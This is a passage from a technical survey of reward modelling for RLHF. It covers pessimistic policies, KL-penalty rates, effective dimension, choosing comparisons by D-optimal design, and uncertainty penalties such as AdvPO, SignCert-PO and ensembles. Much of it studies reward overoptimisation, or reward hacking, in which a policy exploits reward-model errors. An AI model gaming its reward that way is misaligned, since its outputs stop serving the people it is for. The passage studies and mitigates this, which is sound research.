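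Ranking the responses by their lower bounds avoids the mistake. This rule chooses response 4 because thousands of comparisons support its score. With only 100 comparisons, response 4's lower bound would be negative and the rule would choose response 3, losing only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the loss of such a policy is at most of order 1/√n. In their simulations of this example, with 10 to 500 comparisons, the policy based on lower bounds improved and the greedy policy did not.

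### The pessimistic rule

Pessimism means choosing a policy by a lower confidence bound on its reward. Zhu and colleagues take all the weights θ that the lemma allows, given θ̂, and value each policy by the least favourable of them. For a linear reward this minimum has a closed form:

(mean features of π − v)·θ̂ − f × ‖mean features of π − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹},

where f is the right-hand side of the lemma and v is a fixed reference vector. The system then uses the policy with the highest value.

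The vector v is included because comparisons determine only differences in reward. Suppose two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). They differ only in the second feature, so comparing them gives no information about the weight on the first. Without v, both responses would receive a very large penalty for that uncertainty, even though it doesn't affect the choice between them. Setting v = (1, 0) removes this penalty. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

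The resulting policy loses at most

2f × ‖mean features of π* − v‖_{(Σ+λI)⁻¹}

compared with the best policy π*. What matters here is how well the data cover the best policy, not how well they cover everything the policy might have chosen. To see why, split the loss into the amount by which the rule undervalues π*, the difference between the two lower bounds, and the amount by which it overvalues its own choice. The rule maximises the lower bound, so the difference cannot count against it. A valid lower bound also never overvalues anything, which leaves only the undervaluation of π*. A greedy rule has no such protection, since it tends to pick the very responses that the head overrates.

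Zhu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound. Among problems where the best policy has a coverage factor of at most Λ, every method loses at least a constant times Λ√(d/n) on some problem, provided n is large enough. Pessimism is therefore optimal in its dependence on d, n and coverage, up to constants. The hard problems in the proof have d/3 prompts, each with its own three features, so nothing learned about one prompt helps with another. Real representations share features between prompts, so a head may need fewer comparisons than this worst case.

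*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) combines pessimism with the KL penalty that developers use in practice. The tighter of its two bounds comes from subtracting a single uncertainty, computed for the policy's average features, because uncertainties for different responses can partly cancel. If v is the average feature vector of the reference policy, this version also does at least as well as the reference policy with high probability, however poor the data are. The other version subtracts a separate penalty from each response's score, which lets developers pass the adjusted scores straight to an algorithm such as PPO. In both versions the loss still shrinks only like 1/√n.

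### Why the KL penalty gives a faster rate

With a KL penalty, the policy changes smoothly with θ̂, whereas a greedy policy can switch to a completely different response after a tiny change in θ̂. The value of the KL-penalized policy has a smooth maximum at θ̂ = θ*, so a small error in θ̂ lowers the value by an amount proportional to the square of the error.

The loss can be computed exactly if the features of the reference policy's responses follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance S. The optimal policy for the fitted reward multiplies each response's probability by exp(η θ̂·φ) and rescales. Multiplying a Gaussian density by such a factor shifts its mean and leaves its covariance unchanged, so the new policy's features have mean

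μ + ηSθ̂.

The KL divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance depends only on this shift and equals (η²/2) θ̂ᵀSθ̂. The true value of the policy, which is expected reward minus 1/η times the divergence, is therefore

θ*·μ + η θ*ᵀSθ̂ − (η/2) θ̂ᵀSθ̂.

Setting θ̂ = θ* gives the best possible value, θ*·μ + (η/2) θ*ᵀSθ*. Subtracting one from the other leaves a loss of exactly

(η/2) (θ̂ − θ*)ᵀ S (θ̂ − θ*).

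For two responses sampled independently from the reference policy, the difference covariance is Σ = 2S, so the loss is (η/4)‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ. If most comparisons have preference probabilities near 1/2, the squared error ‖θ̂ − θ*‖²_Σ is about 4d/n by the large-sample theory of logistic regression, and the loss is about ηd/n. With d = 2,048, n = 32,000 and η = 1, this is 0.064, whereas √(d/n) is 0.25.

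This policy needs no explicit pessimism. Its features shift by ηSθ̂, so they do not change along any direction in which the reference policy's responses do not vary. Comparisons of those responses cannot determine the reward along these directions either.

The same formula shows when training on the head is worthwhile. Even knowing θ* exactly would improve on the reference policy by only (η/2) θ*ᵀSθ*, which is η/4 if the true reward gaps have a root mean square of 1. An expected loss of 0.064η is about a quarter of that. With fewer than about 8,000 comparisons, the loss exceeds the possible gain, and on average the new policy scores worse on the full objective than the reference policy. Lowering η does not help, because it shrinks gain and loss together, but a quadratic penalty on θ does, because it pulls the noisy weights towards zero. The 8,000 figure is optimistic, because the large-sample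 formula understates the error when there are only a few comparisons per feature.

### The general result and its conditions

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a similar bound without assuming Gaussian features. The loss is at most η times the fitted reward's average squared error on responses from a policy that is optimal for some mixture of the true and fitted rewards. Latham and Moharrami show that when a reward is off by at most ε on every response, the loss is at most the smaller of 2ε and ηε²/2. With ε = 0.1 and η = 1, these are 0.2 and 0.005, so the loss is at most 0.005.

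Zhao and colleagues' result implies that a linear head needs on the order of ηd/ε comparisons to reach a loss of ε, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the size of the rewards. They also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can do better on every problem. The fast rate is better than the slower one only when ηd/n is smaller than √(d/n), which means η is below √(n/d). With 32,000 comparisons on 2,048 features, this limit is about 4, and a developer who optimises harder than that gets only the slower rate.

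The bound uses the squared error on the new policy's responses, but the comparisons usually come from the old policy. Zhao and colleagues therefore collect data in two stages. They fit a reward to comparisons from the reference policy, train an intermediate policy on that reward, and then collect most of their comparisons from the intermediate policy. The first stage needs on the order of η²D² comparisons, where D² measures how poorly the reference policy covers the features and is at best proportional to d. With two stages, poor coverage adds a term to the total number of comparisons needed instead of multiplying the total.

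With a fixed dataset, a coverage factor multiplies the number of comparisons needed. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves the fast rate for a policy trained directly on the fitted reward, with no pessimism. The proof relies on the KL penalty, which limits how much more likely any response can become. With rewards between −LB and LB, that limit is a factor of exp(2ηLB). For η = 1, this is 7.4 when LB = 1 and about 22,000 when LB = 5.

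Pessimism removes this exponential factor. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) summarises the results for the usual KL penalty. Without pessimism, the fast rate requires either data that cover every policy or a number of comparisons that can grow exponentially with η. Pessimistic methods need data that cover only the best policy, and the number of comparisons they need grows as a power of η. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for tasks with several steps.

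All these results assume that the comparisons cover the responses the reference policy produces. The four-response example shows what can happen when they don't. If the reference policy picks each response equally often and η = 1, the KL-regularised policy after the misleading label still loses about 0.6 compared with the optimum, however many times people compare responses 1 and 2. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty in InstructGPT as a form of pessimism, but it is an imperfect form because it depends on how likely the reference policy is to give a response, not on whether anyone has compared that response with another.

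A further error comes from training the policy on a limited set of prompts. In January 2026, Li, Yi and colleagues studied this error alone by assuming that the true reward is known and linear, so their n is the number of prompts. If the prompts' features gradually cover the feature space, the loss is of order 1/√n plus a term for unfinished optimisation. With stochastic gradient steps, that term shrinks like the number of steps to the power −1/8, so halving it takes 256 times as many steps.

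Li, Yi and colleagues also prove that training recovers θ* exactly if the prompts cover every direction well enough. But when d = 2,048 and the features and θ* have length at most 1, their condition requires about 25 trillion prompts. They consider full coverage unrealistic, so most of their analysis relies on the weaker assumption.

### What the bounds give in practice

The constants in these theorems matter as much as the rates. The table applies the bound √(d/n)/γ to a head with 2,048 weights, using the γ from the proof. For comparison, the last column shows the largest possible error from predicting that every pair is equally good.

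| LB | 1/γ as the lemma states it | 1/γ from the proof | Error bound, n = 32,000 | Error bound, n = 1 million | Largest error when predicting ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 9.5 | 2.4 | 0.43 | 2 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 57 | 14 | 2.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 150 | 22,000 | 5,600 | 1,000 | 10 |

With 32,000 comparisons, about as many as the ranked prompts used for InstructGPT, the bound is uninformative. A head that had learned nothing would satisfy it in every row, and for any other value of LB. The bound becomes informative only above about 41,000 comparisons. The mistake in the lemma's γ hides this, because it would give a bound of 1.3 at LB = 1, which looks informative.

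Heads fitted to real data can have a far larger LB. Latham and Moharrami fitted two heads to about 74,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, using 768 features from a frozen text encoder and scaling each feature vector to length 1. The longer of the two weight vectors had length about 116, and with B = 116, 1/γ is more than 10¹⁰⁰.

Such numbers reflect the method of proof more than the quality of the heads. The proof needs a limit only on the reward gaps, which can be moderate even with a long weight vector if the features of the compared responses are similar. It also combines the largest possible label noise with the smallest possible curvature, although p(1 − p) determines both and cannot be large and small for the same comparison. Latham and Moharrami derive a tighter version that accounts for this link.

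When two responses have nearly equal rewards, the large-sample estimate of the error is 2√(d/n), or about 0.5 at n = 32,000. If the true gaps have a root mean square of 1 and both gaps and errors are roughly Gaussian, a head with this error would rank the better response higher in about 85% of pairs like those in its training data. This estimate is more useful than the guaranteed bound, but it is only approximate.

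### Effective dimension

The count d treats all 2,048 directions as equally hard to learn, although the compared responses may barely differ along most of them. The proof of Lemma 3.1 contains a smaller quantity, which Zhu and colleagues then replace by d for simplicity. If s₁, …, s_d are the eigenvalues of Σ, this quantity is the effective dimension

d_λ = s₁/(s₁ + λ) + … + s_d/(s_d + λ).

A direction with an eigenvalue far above λ counts as nearly 1, and one far below λ counts as nearly 0. Keeping d_λ in the proof gives an error bound of

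√(d_λ/n)/γ + 2B√λ.

A larger λ lowers the effective dimension but increases the other term, which accounts for the component of θ* in directions that no longer count toward the effective dimension.

Suppose the eigenvalues are proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and sum to 2. With λ = 0.001, the effective dimension d_λ is about 54, compared with d = 2,048. For L = B = 1 and 32,000 comparisons, the bound falls from 2.4 to about 0.45, so it is no longer vacuous. If the eigenvalues were all equal, d_λ would be about half of d and the bound would improve much less.

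Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to lie close to a low-dimensional surface, which would favour a fast decline in the eigenvalues of Σ. Developers with stored representations can check this by computing the eigenvalues. But a low effective dimension improves only the average error on pairs like those in the data. Along a direction that the data barely cover, the error can still be up to 1/√λ times larger, a factor of 32 in this example.

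### When the head is nonlinear or φ is learned

Without the linearity assumption, the error bound shrinks much more slowly as comparisons are added. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* gives a bound for a neural network fitted to frozen embeddings, assuming only that preference probabilities vary smoothly with the embedding. With n comparisons, the bound shrinks no faster than n^(−2β/(2β + d)), where β measures smoothness and d is the embedding dimension. With β = 2 and d = 2,048, the power is at most 1/513, so halving the bound takes at least 2⁵¹³ times as many comparisons, whereas a linear head needs only twice as many to halve the squared error. Small nonlinear heads nevertheless often predict better than linear ones, as in Kirin's experiment, so real preferences must have more structure than smoothness alone.

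Training the backbone causes two further problems for the theory. First, the d in the bound becomes the number of trained parameters. The LoRA setup described earlier trains about 1.2 million, so √(d/n) at 32,000 comparisons is 6.1 instead of 0.25. Second, the reward is no longer linear in the parameters. Zhu and colleagues extend their lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the bound gains a term that depends on the reward's curvature and does not shrink with more data. If the reward, its gradient and the parameters are all at most 1 in size and the second derivatives are at most 0.01, this term alone leaves an error of about 0.3 times the constant C. They leave open how to obtain a bound that goes to zero as the data grows.

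Models with a trained backbone usually predict preferences better, despite their weaker guarantees. A developer who wants both the better predictions and the stronger guarantee can fine-tune the backbone on one set of comparisons and fit the new head on another, as described earlier. Using the same comparisons for both stages breaks the proof, because φ then depends on the label noise, so the gradient at θ* no longer averages to zero. Zhu and colleagues list valid confidence bounds for a slowly changing φ as an open problem.

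## Uncertainty from a linear head: which comparisons to collect and which scores to distrust

The quantity vᵀΣ⁻¹v in the previous section's bounds is useful even though the bounds are too loose to serve as error bars. For two responses whose representations differ by v, it measures how uncertain the difference between their scores is, given the existing comparisons. Developers can compute it without a label for the pair, so they can use it to choose which pairs people should compare. After fitting the head, they can also use it to lower scores that rest on little evidence.

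### The standard error of a predicted gap

By the large-sample theory of logistic regression, the fitted weights scatter around the true ones with covariance H⁻¹/n, where H is the Hessian of the loss at the fit. The predicted gap θ̂·v therefore has a standard error of

s(v) = √(vᵀH⁻¹v / n) ≈ 2√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v / n).

The approximation holds when most compared pairs have a win probability near 1/2. With 2,048 features and 32,000 comparisons, it gives a standard error of about 0.5 for a typical compared pair, which matches the earlier estimate. If a new pair has four times the average value, its standard error is about 1, and the 95% interval around a predicted gap of 1 runs from about −1 to 3.

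For a linear head this takes almost no computation. On Gemma 2B, H⁻¹ has 4.2 million entries and fits in 17 megabytes, and computing s(v) takes a few millionths of the arithmetic needed to run a 500-token response through the backbone. Applying the same formula to all of the network's weights would need a matrix with 6 × 10¹⁸ entries, or about 24 million terabytes. Even simpler whole-network measures can take too much memory. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) measured how far the parameters of a reward model's head would have to move to reverse a judgement. They left out the other parameters because including them requires a separate gradient for every response, and they ran out of memory even with fairly small reward models.

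A quadratic penalty changes H to H + λI, which keeps the standard error finite in directions in which the comparisons never vary. Along such a direction, a difference of length 1 has a standard error of 1/√(λn). With 32,000 comparisons, that is 0.56 for λ = 0.0001 and 5.6 for λ = 0.000001. The reported uncertainty in these directions therefore comes entirely from the penalty. A developer who chose λ for accuracy on held-out pairs may get error bars that are far too small where the comparisons provide no evidence.

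### Choosing comparisons by their information

Let A be the sum of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over all comparisons so far, plus λnI if there is a penalty. The larger the determinant of A, the smaller the region of plausible weights. D-optimal design, a classical method from the statistics of experiments, picks the comparisons that make this determinant as large as possible. One more comparison with feature difference z multiplies it by

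1 + p(1 − p) s(z)².

A pair is informative if the head's estimate of the reward gap is uncertain and neither response is almost certain to win. In the earlier example with three features, the third never varied. With λn = 1, a 101st comparison that varied the first feature would raise the determinant by about 1%, while one that varied the third would raise it by 25%.

The rule differs from the common advice to label the pairs whose predicted outcome is closest to 50%. Two nearly identical responses also have a predicted outcome near 50%, and comparing them reveals almost nothing. Along any one direction, a bigger difference between the responses makes the comparison more informative until the predicted win rate reaches about 92%. Beyond that point, the comparison becomes less informative because the outcome is too predictable.

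Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight selection rules, comparing D-optimal selection with alternatives that included choosing the most uncertain outcomes, choosing the largest predicted gaps, maximising the determinant of the feature differences without the factor p(1 − p), and BatchBALD, a Bayesian method for deep networks. They used responses from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. In each round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, giving 22,500 possible pairs, and each rule chose 125 to 1,000 pairs from a random 20,000. A public reward model supplied the labels. They then retrained their own reward model and measured how well it ranked 500 responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, and how good its top choice was.

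D-optimal selection and a variant that also counts earlier comparisons did best on both measures, and their results varied least over five repetitions. The paper shows this in curves and doesn't give a single number for the labels saved. Smaller batches with more frequent retraining helped. Allowing comparisons between responses to different prompts improved every method in most cases, especially the one that chose comparisons with uncertain outcomes.

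Finding the best set of 500 pairs among 20,000 is intractable. Shen, Sun and Ton start with every candidate included, compute how fast the determinant would fall as each pair's weight decreases, and keep the 500 pairs for which it would fall fastest. This is quick, but because it scores each pair separately, it can select near-duplicates that an exact search would avoid.

Their reward model was a network with three hidden layers on top of the frozen embedding, rather than a linear head. They applied the formula to the last hidden layer, which changed with every retraining. They conjecture that the method worked because "the embeddings are already close to linear features". The experiment supports this only weakly, since the linear features could have come from the hidden layers instead. Running the same selection with a bare linear head on the stored embeddings would test the conjecture directly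 and take less computation.

### Two DeepMind systems

D-optimal design counts all information about θ, including information about responses nobody would want to use. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, showed that it matters whether the information concerns useful responses. Its reward model consisted of ten small nonlinear heads on the last layer of Google's small Gemini Nano model. A stop-gradient kept the backbone fixed by blocking the training signal from the heads. Each head started from different random weights, and a penalty pulled it back towards them. The heads' predictions converged where the comparisons determined the reward and kept their initial differences elsewhere, so their disagreement served as a measure of uncertainty.

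For each prompt the system sampled 100 responses and chose two for comparison. One rule, infomax, chose the pair for which the heads' predictions of the outcome differed most. Another, double Thompson sampling, drew two heads at random and compared the responses each scored highest, so that both responses had some chance of being the best. Infomax did well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept choosing responses that earlier labels had shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth of the labels to reach the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. The best method without uncertainty estimates was clearly worse than double Thompson sampling. With a linear head, double Thompson sampling needs no ensemble, because one can draw θ directly from a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹/n.

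All the learning curves levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. They say that tuning the backbone too would improve performance. The frozen Gemma head described earlier levelled off similarly, gaining nothing between 40,000 and 400,000 comparisons.

Their successor system, described in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), does tune the backbone. One head on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model estimates the reward, and training it updates the backbone too. Another 100 small heads provide the uncertainty. Each adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a network trained on the comparisons. Gradients from these heads don't reach the backbone, so the labels change φ only through the reward head.

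The system updates the reward model and the language model after every 64 comparisons. For each prompt, it samples 16 responses from the current policy and requests a label for the pair whose predicted outcome varies most across the 100 heads. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary offline RLHF with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues predict that a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion, but this extrapolates fitted curves far beyond the data.

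Uncertainty estimates account for only part of the tenfold saving. Updating both models continually, with random pairs and no uncertainty heads, did much better than the offline method. The selection rule is essentially infomax, which performed worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. It may work better now because the candidates come from a policy that keeps improving, so fewer of them are poor responses not worth investigating.

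The move from the older design to the newer one suggests that the reward estimate benefits from a φ that adapts, while the uncertainty heads can work on whatever φ the backbone currently provides. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty-aware reward models, supports the first point, since accuracy was higher with fine-tuned base models, though no single uncertainty method was best everywhere. But Asghari and colleagues did not test a version with a fully frozen backbone, or one in which the uncertainty heads also trained the backbone. They may have kept the 100 heads out of the backbone's training only because this saves a great deal of computation. They list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work. They also report that a nonlinear head did no better than a linear one when the system had no uncertainty heads, which agrees with the earlier finding that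 a linear head is enough once the backbone adapts to it.

In the DeepMind studies and the one by Shen, Sun and Ton, the labels came from a reward model instead of people. DeepMind's labelling models were larger than the models in training and drew their labels from the Bradley–Terry model, so the simulated preferences contained no cycles. Informative comparisons often pair unfamiliar responses of similar quality. People may judge these less consistently than a simulator, so the savings with human labellers could be smaller.

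### How selection finds the head's errors

Optimising against a head exposes errors that hardly affect its average accuracy. Suppose the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the head measures it correctly. One response in a hundred contains a flaw that lowers its true reward by 2. The flaw appeared in only one training comparison, which the flawed response happened to win. A head fitted with a weak penalty then adds 5 to the score of any response with the flaw.

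| N | Fitted score of the best-of-N choice | Its true reward | True reward when choosing by lower bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4.3 | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 3.2 |

As the sample grows, the fitted score keeps rising, but the true reward peaks and then falls because a larger sample is more likely to include a flawed response. The standard error of the flaw's weight is about 11. Subtracting one standard error turns the bonus of 5 into a deduction of 6, and best-of-N stops selecting the flawed responses. Benchmark pairs would rarely contain the flaw, so a head can do well on a benchmark and still choose badly in best-of-N.

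The decline depends on the flaw being rare and large. If the fitted and true scores of the sampled responses were jointly Gaussian with a correlation of 0.7, best-of-N would achieve 70% of the gain from perfect scores, for every N. An inaccurate linear head would then waste some samples but do no harm. For true reward to fall as N grows, the head's errors must be concentrated in unusual responses, or the true reward must diverge from the linear fit at the extremes.

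A direction along which the compared responses never differ has a different effect, because a penalised fit gives it a weight of zero. The reward then does not push the policy along that direction, but it also does not fall if moving that way makes responses worse.

### Penalties on uncertain scores

Most practical work on this problem has used ensembles. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models and scored each response by the lowest of their scores, or by the average minus a multiple of their variance. With PPO, both rules always reduced overoptimisation and did better than a single reward model. However, running several full reward models takes a lot of compute, and a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of the variance. In *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues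 (2026) calculate that with five members the estimated variance is typically off by 71%.

They also show how the ensemble rules relate. If an adversary may shift the distribution of plausible rewards, at a cost that depends on how far it moves, the worst-case reward of a response is

−(1/η) log E[exp(−ηr)],

where E averages over the plausible rewards r. A small η gives the average of the ensemble, and a very large η gives its lowest member. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the expression equals μ − ησ²/2. A linear head provides this Gaussian directly, with no ensemble. At η = 1, a standard error of 0.5 lowers the score by 0.13, and a standard error of 3 lowers it by 4.5. Using the same η here as in the KL penalty is a simplification that Hahami and colleagues acknowledge, since caution about the reward and closeness to the reference policy are separate choices. The formula also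 helps only if the variance tracks the actual errors.

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tested a last-layer uncertainty penalty in reinforcement learning. They measured a response's uncertainty as √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), where M is the sum of φφᵀ over all training responses plus a small multiple of I. A 13-billion-parameter reward model stood in for human judgement and labelled the data for a 7-billion-parameter one. During PPO, the uncertainty rose with the gap between the two models' scores. On Reddit summaries, it tracked that gap better than disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter reward models did.

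Their training method, AdvPO, applies the penalty to the policy's average features minus those of a set of reference responses, as in the pessimistic rule of Zhu, Jordan and Jiao. With reward models trained on human labels, evaluators (GPT-4 combined with people) preferred AdvPO's summaries to those of ordinary PPO in 75% of cases and preferred PPO's in 18%. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the figures were 31% and 20%. Good reference responses account for much of the gain on summaries, where AdvPO beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%.

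The matrix M can hide a gap in the data because it sums over single responses, whereas Σ averages over differences between compared responses. In the earlier example, every training response was in English, so the comparisons did not determine the weight on "is in English". If that feature is 1 for English and 0 for any other language, it appears thoroughly covered in M, and it adds nothing to φᵀM⁻¹φ for a French response. Σ correctly gives unbounded uncertainty for the difference between a French and an English response.

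An ensemble of several linear heads on one backbone would take less compute than an ensemble of several networks. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three heads on a shared 1.3-billion-parameter encoder and gave each response the lowest of the three scores. Under PPO, this ensemble resisted overoptimisation about as well as three separate reward models. But they trained the encoder along with the heads. On a frozen backbone, three heads that minimise the same penalised loss on the same comparisons would be identical, because the loss is convex and has a single minimum. To differ usefully, each head needs its own resample of the comparisons or a penalty that pulls it towards its own random starting point.

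Ono and colleagues use no training data at all. In the reinforcement learning algorithm they start from, a response gains probability if its score is above the average for its group of samples, and loses probability if it is below. Let v be the response's features minus the group's average features. The smallest change to θ that reverses the sign of θ·v has length

|θ·v| / ‖v‖.

SignCert-PO reduces the influence of responses for which this length is small, and reverses it where the length is smallest. In effect, it replaces Σ with the identity matrix, treating errors in every direction of θ as equally likely. This discards the information about coverage, but the method works with a reward model whose training data are not public, and it adds almost nothing to training time. The table gives the share of Reddit summaries that a stronger reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano preferred to human-written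 ones.

| Method | Pythia 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection beyond the KL penalty | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% |
| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% |

Both last-layer methods helped most with the smallest model, whose reward model was the least reliable, and made little difference with the strongest. On Qwen2.5 1.5B, neither beat the unprotected baseline, while a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%. SignCert-PO does not replace the KL penalty, because when that penalty was very weak, the true reward collapsed with or without SignCert-PO.

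Ono and colleagues applied the head-only formula to fully fine-tuned reward models. It still predicted which judgements would stay the same after random changes to all the network's parameters, with a rank correlation of 0.72. So a calculation on the head can be informative even when the whole network has been fine-tuned.

### Pessimistic best-of-N

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a way to penalize unusual responses in best-of-N sampling. A small network is trained to predict a frozen reward model's hidden state at a chosen layer, using a language model's ordinary answers to the GSM8K training problems. This training needs prompts but no human labels. The network's predictions are accurate for similar answers and poor for unusual ones, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each response's reward score and returns the response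 with the highest result.

They sampled up to 512 answers per problem from Llama 3.2 3B. The table shows the share of correct choices at the best N and at N = 512 on GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of reasoning tasks.

| Choice based on | GSM8K, best N | N = 512 | MATH-500, best N | N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward score | 79.3% | 71.5% | 11.5% | 8.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
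| Familiarity | 81.3% | 80.3% | 13.6% | 11.9% | 22.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% | 81.1% | 12.3% | 10.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |

With the reward score alone, accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost 8 points between the best N and N = 512. The penalty removed most of that decline. On the two unfamiliar datasets, ignoring the reward score worked best. A moderate penalty cannot correct scores that are wrong on most of the candidates.

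Part of the gain may come from answer format. In Yu and colleagues' example, the penalty demoted a long, wrong solution that also lacked the required final line, and promoted a short, correct one that had it. A preference for typical answers favours the expected format. This helps on problems with a checkable final answer, but it might suppress unusual but excellent responses in open-ended writing.

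The predictor worked better when its target was the reward model's own features. With a random network as the target, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 74.9%. A larger predictor with half the error did slightly worse than a small one, probably because it also predicted unusual responses well. By contrast, s(v) depends on only one such training choice, λ, and it measures coverage by labelled comparisons. Prediction error measures only how closely a response resembles the language model's usual output, so it can be low for a response that differs from its rivals in a way that no labelled comparison covers.

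Yu and colleagues also prove that, if the true reward is linear and strong conditions hold, the advantage of the penalised choice over ordinary best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(log N). Under the same conditions, the gap in reward between the penalised choice and the best candidate becomes a negligible fraction of the best candidate's reward.

### Refitting the head during reinforcement learning

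One can update the head as the policy changes instead of distrusting its scores on unfamiliar responses. Refitting a linear head takes seconds, so this is feasible at every step, but it needs labels for the new responses. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, get these labels from the reward model itself. After each policy update, they take the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and train on the pair as if a person had preferred the higher-scoring one.

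The paper's own method, R2M, freezes the reward model's backbone and trains the scoring head together with an attention module that takes the policy's current hidden states as input. The baseline refits only the head. The table shows results with RLOO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response with the other responses to the same prompt. The dialogue figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

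| Reward model during training | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Dialogue, Qwen2.5 3B | Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 21.9% | 75.3% |
| Head refitted | 31.0% | 23.2% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 24.8% | 81.6% |

Refitting only the head on its own labels gained 1 to 3 points on dialogue and lost 8 on summaries. Self-made labels help so little because the head already ranks the chosen winner higher, so θ·z is positive and a gradient step adds a positive multiple of z to θ. The step always makes θ longer and widens the existing gap, so if the head ranked the pair wrongly, it becomes more confident in the mistake. Self-labelling may not explain the whole loss on summaries, because training the reward model beforehand on labelled pairs also lowered that score, to 67.3%.

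R2M also uses self-made labels, but its attention module brings in information that the reward model's own φ lacks. R2M reached 77–79% accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-labelled preferences, compared with 72.3% for the fixed reward model. The gain therefore seems to come from a richer representation, so it is weak evidence for refitting θ on an unchanged one. Refitting the head on fresh human comparisons of the policy's current responses would be a fairer test of the head-only design. The method of Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, described earlier, approximates this without new labels by reweighting the old human ones.

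### Confidence that depends on φ

The standard errors above assume that the true reward is linear in φ. If φ gives two responses the same vector, then v = 0, and the head predicts a gap of 0 with a standard error of 0, even though people may strongly prefer one of the responses. An ensemble of heads on the same φ does not help, because every function of φ gives both responses the same score.

The error bars can also be narrow and wrong when the vectors differ. In the earlier refusal example, the head learned a single gap of 0.99 in favour of refusing, although the true gap was 2 for harmful requests and −2 for harmless ones. With 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval for the learned gap runs from 0.95 to 1.03. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval around a value that is wrong for both kinds of request.

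In Zhang and colleagues' theorem, the bound on the gap between true and predicted reward includes a constant for such errors, which come from whatever the last layer misses. They drop the constant because it is the same for every response, but the actual error can vary. It can be near zero for most responses and close to that constant for those that a policy learns to produce.

The evidence on shared backbones is mixed. Ahmed and colleagues cite earlier work by Gleave and Irving in which disagreement between heads on one backbone was only weakly related to the reward model's errors on summaries. They suspect the narrow task was responsible, and their own three heads did reduce overoptimisation. Separate networks do not fully solve the problem, since they can all learn the same spurious feature, as Ono and colleagues note from earlier experiments with ensembles.

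This problem also affects which comparisons a system collects. A pair with v = 0 adds nothing to the determinant in D-optimal design, and the 100 heads of the newer DeepMind system would all predict the same outcome for it. Both rules would therefore skip the comparisons that could expose the fault in φ. A system with a frozen backbone cannot recover, because φ is fixed. The newer system also trains its backbone on the labels, so it can in principle recover, but only if other comparisons happen to change φ in a way that separates the two vectors.

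Developers can guard against this by reserving part of the labelling budget for random pairs of the current policy's responses, with several labels per pair. They can then sort these pairs by s(v) and check whether the observed win rates differ from the predicted ones by more than s(v) and labelling noise would explain. If they do for pairs with a small s(v), the problem is in φ or the Bradley–Terry model, and the next step is to change the layer, head or backbone before collecting more comparisons.

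## Private reward learning: a case where the design and the theory meet

Comparisons can expose the people who supply them. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the Bay Area who asks a chatbot about switching Parkinson's drugs. The prompt contains no name, but its details could identify the writer, and attackers can sometimes extract training texts from a model. In March 2026 Cho and Sun proposed fitting a linear head on a frozen backbone under a formal privacy guarantee, and proved an error bound for the resulting policy. They also ran an experiment, so readers can check whether the theorem covers it.

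### What differential privacy guarantees

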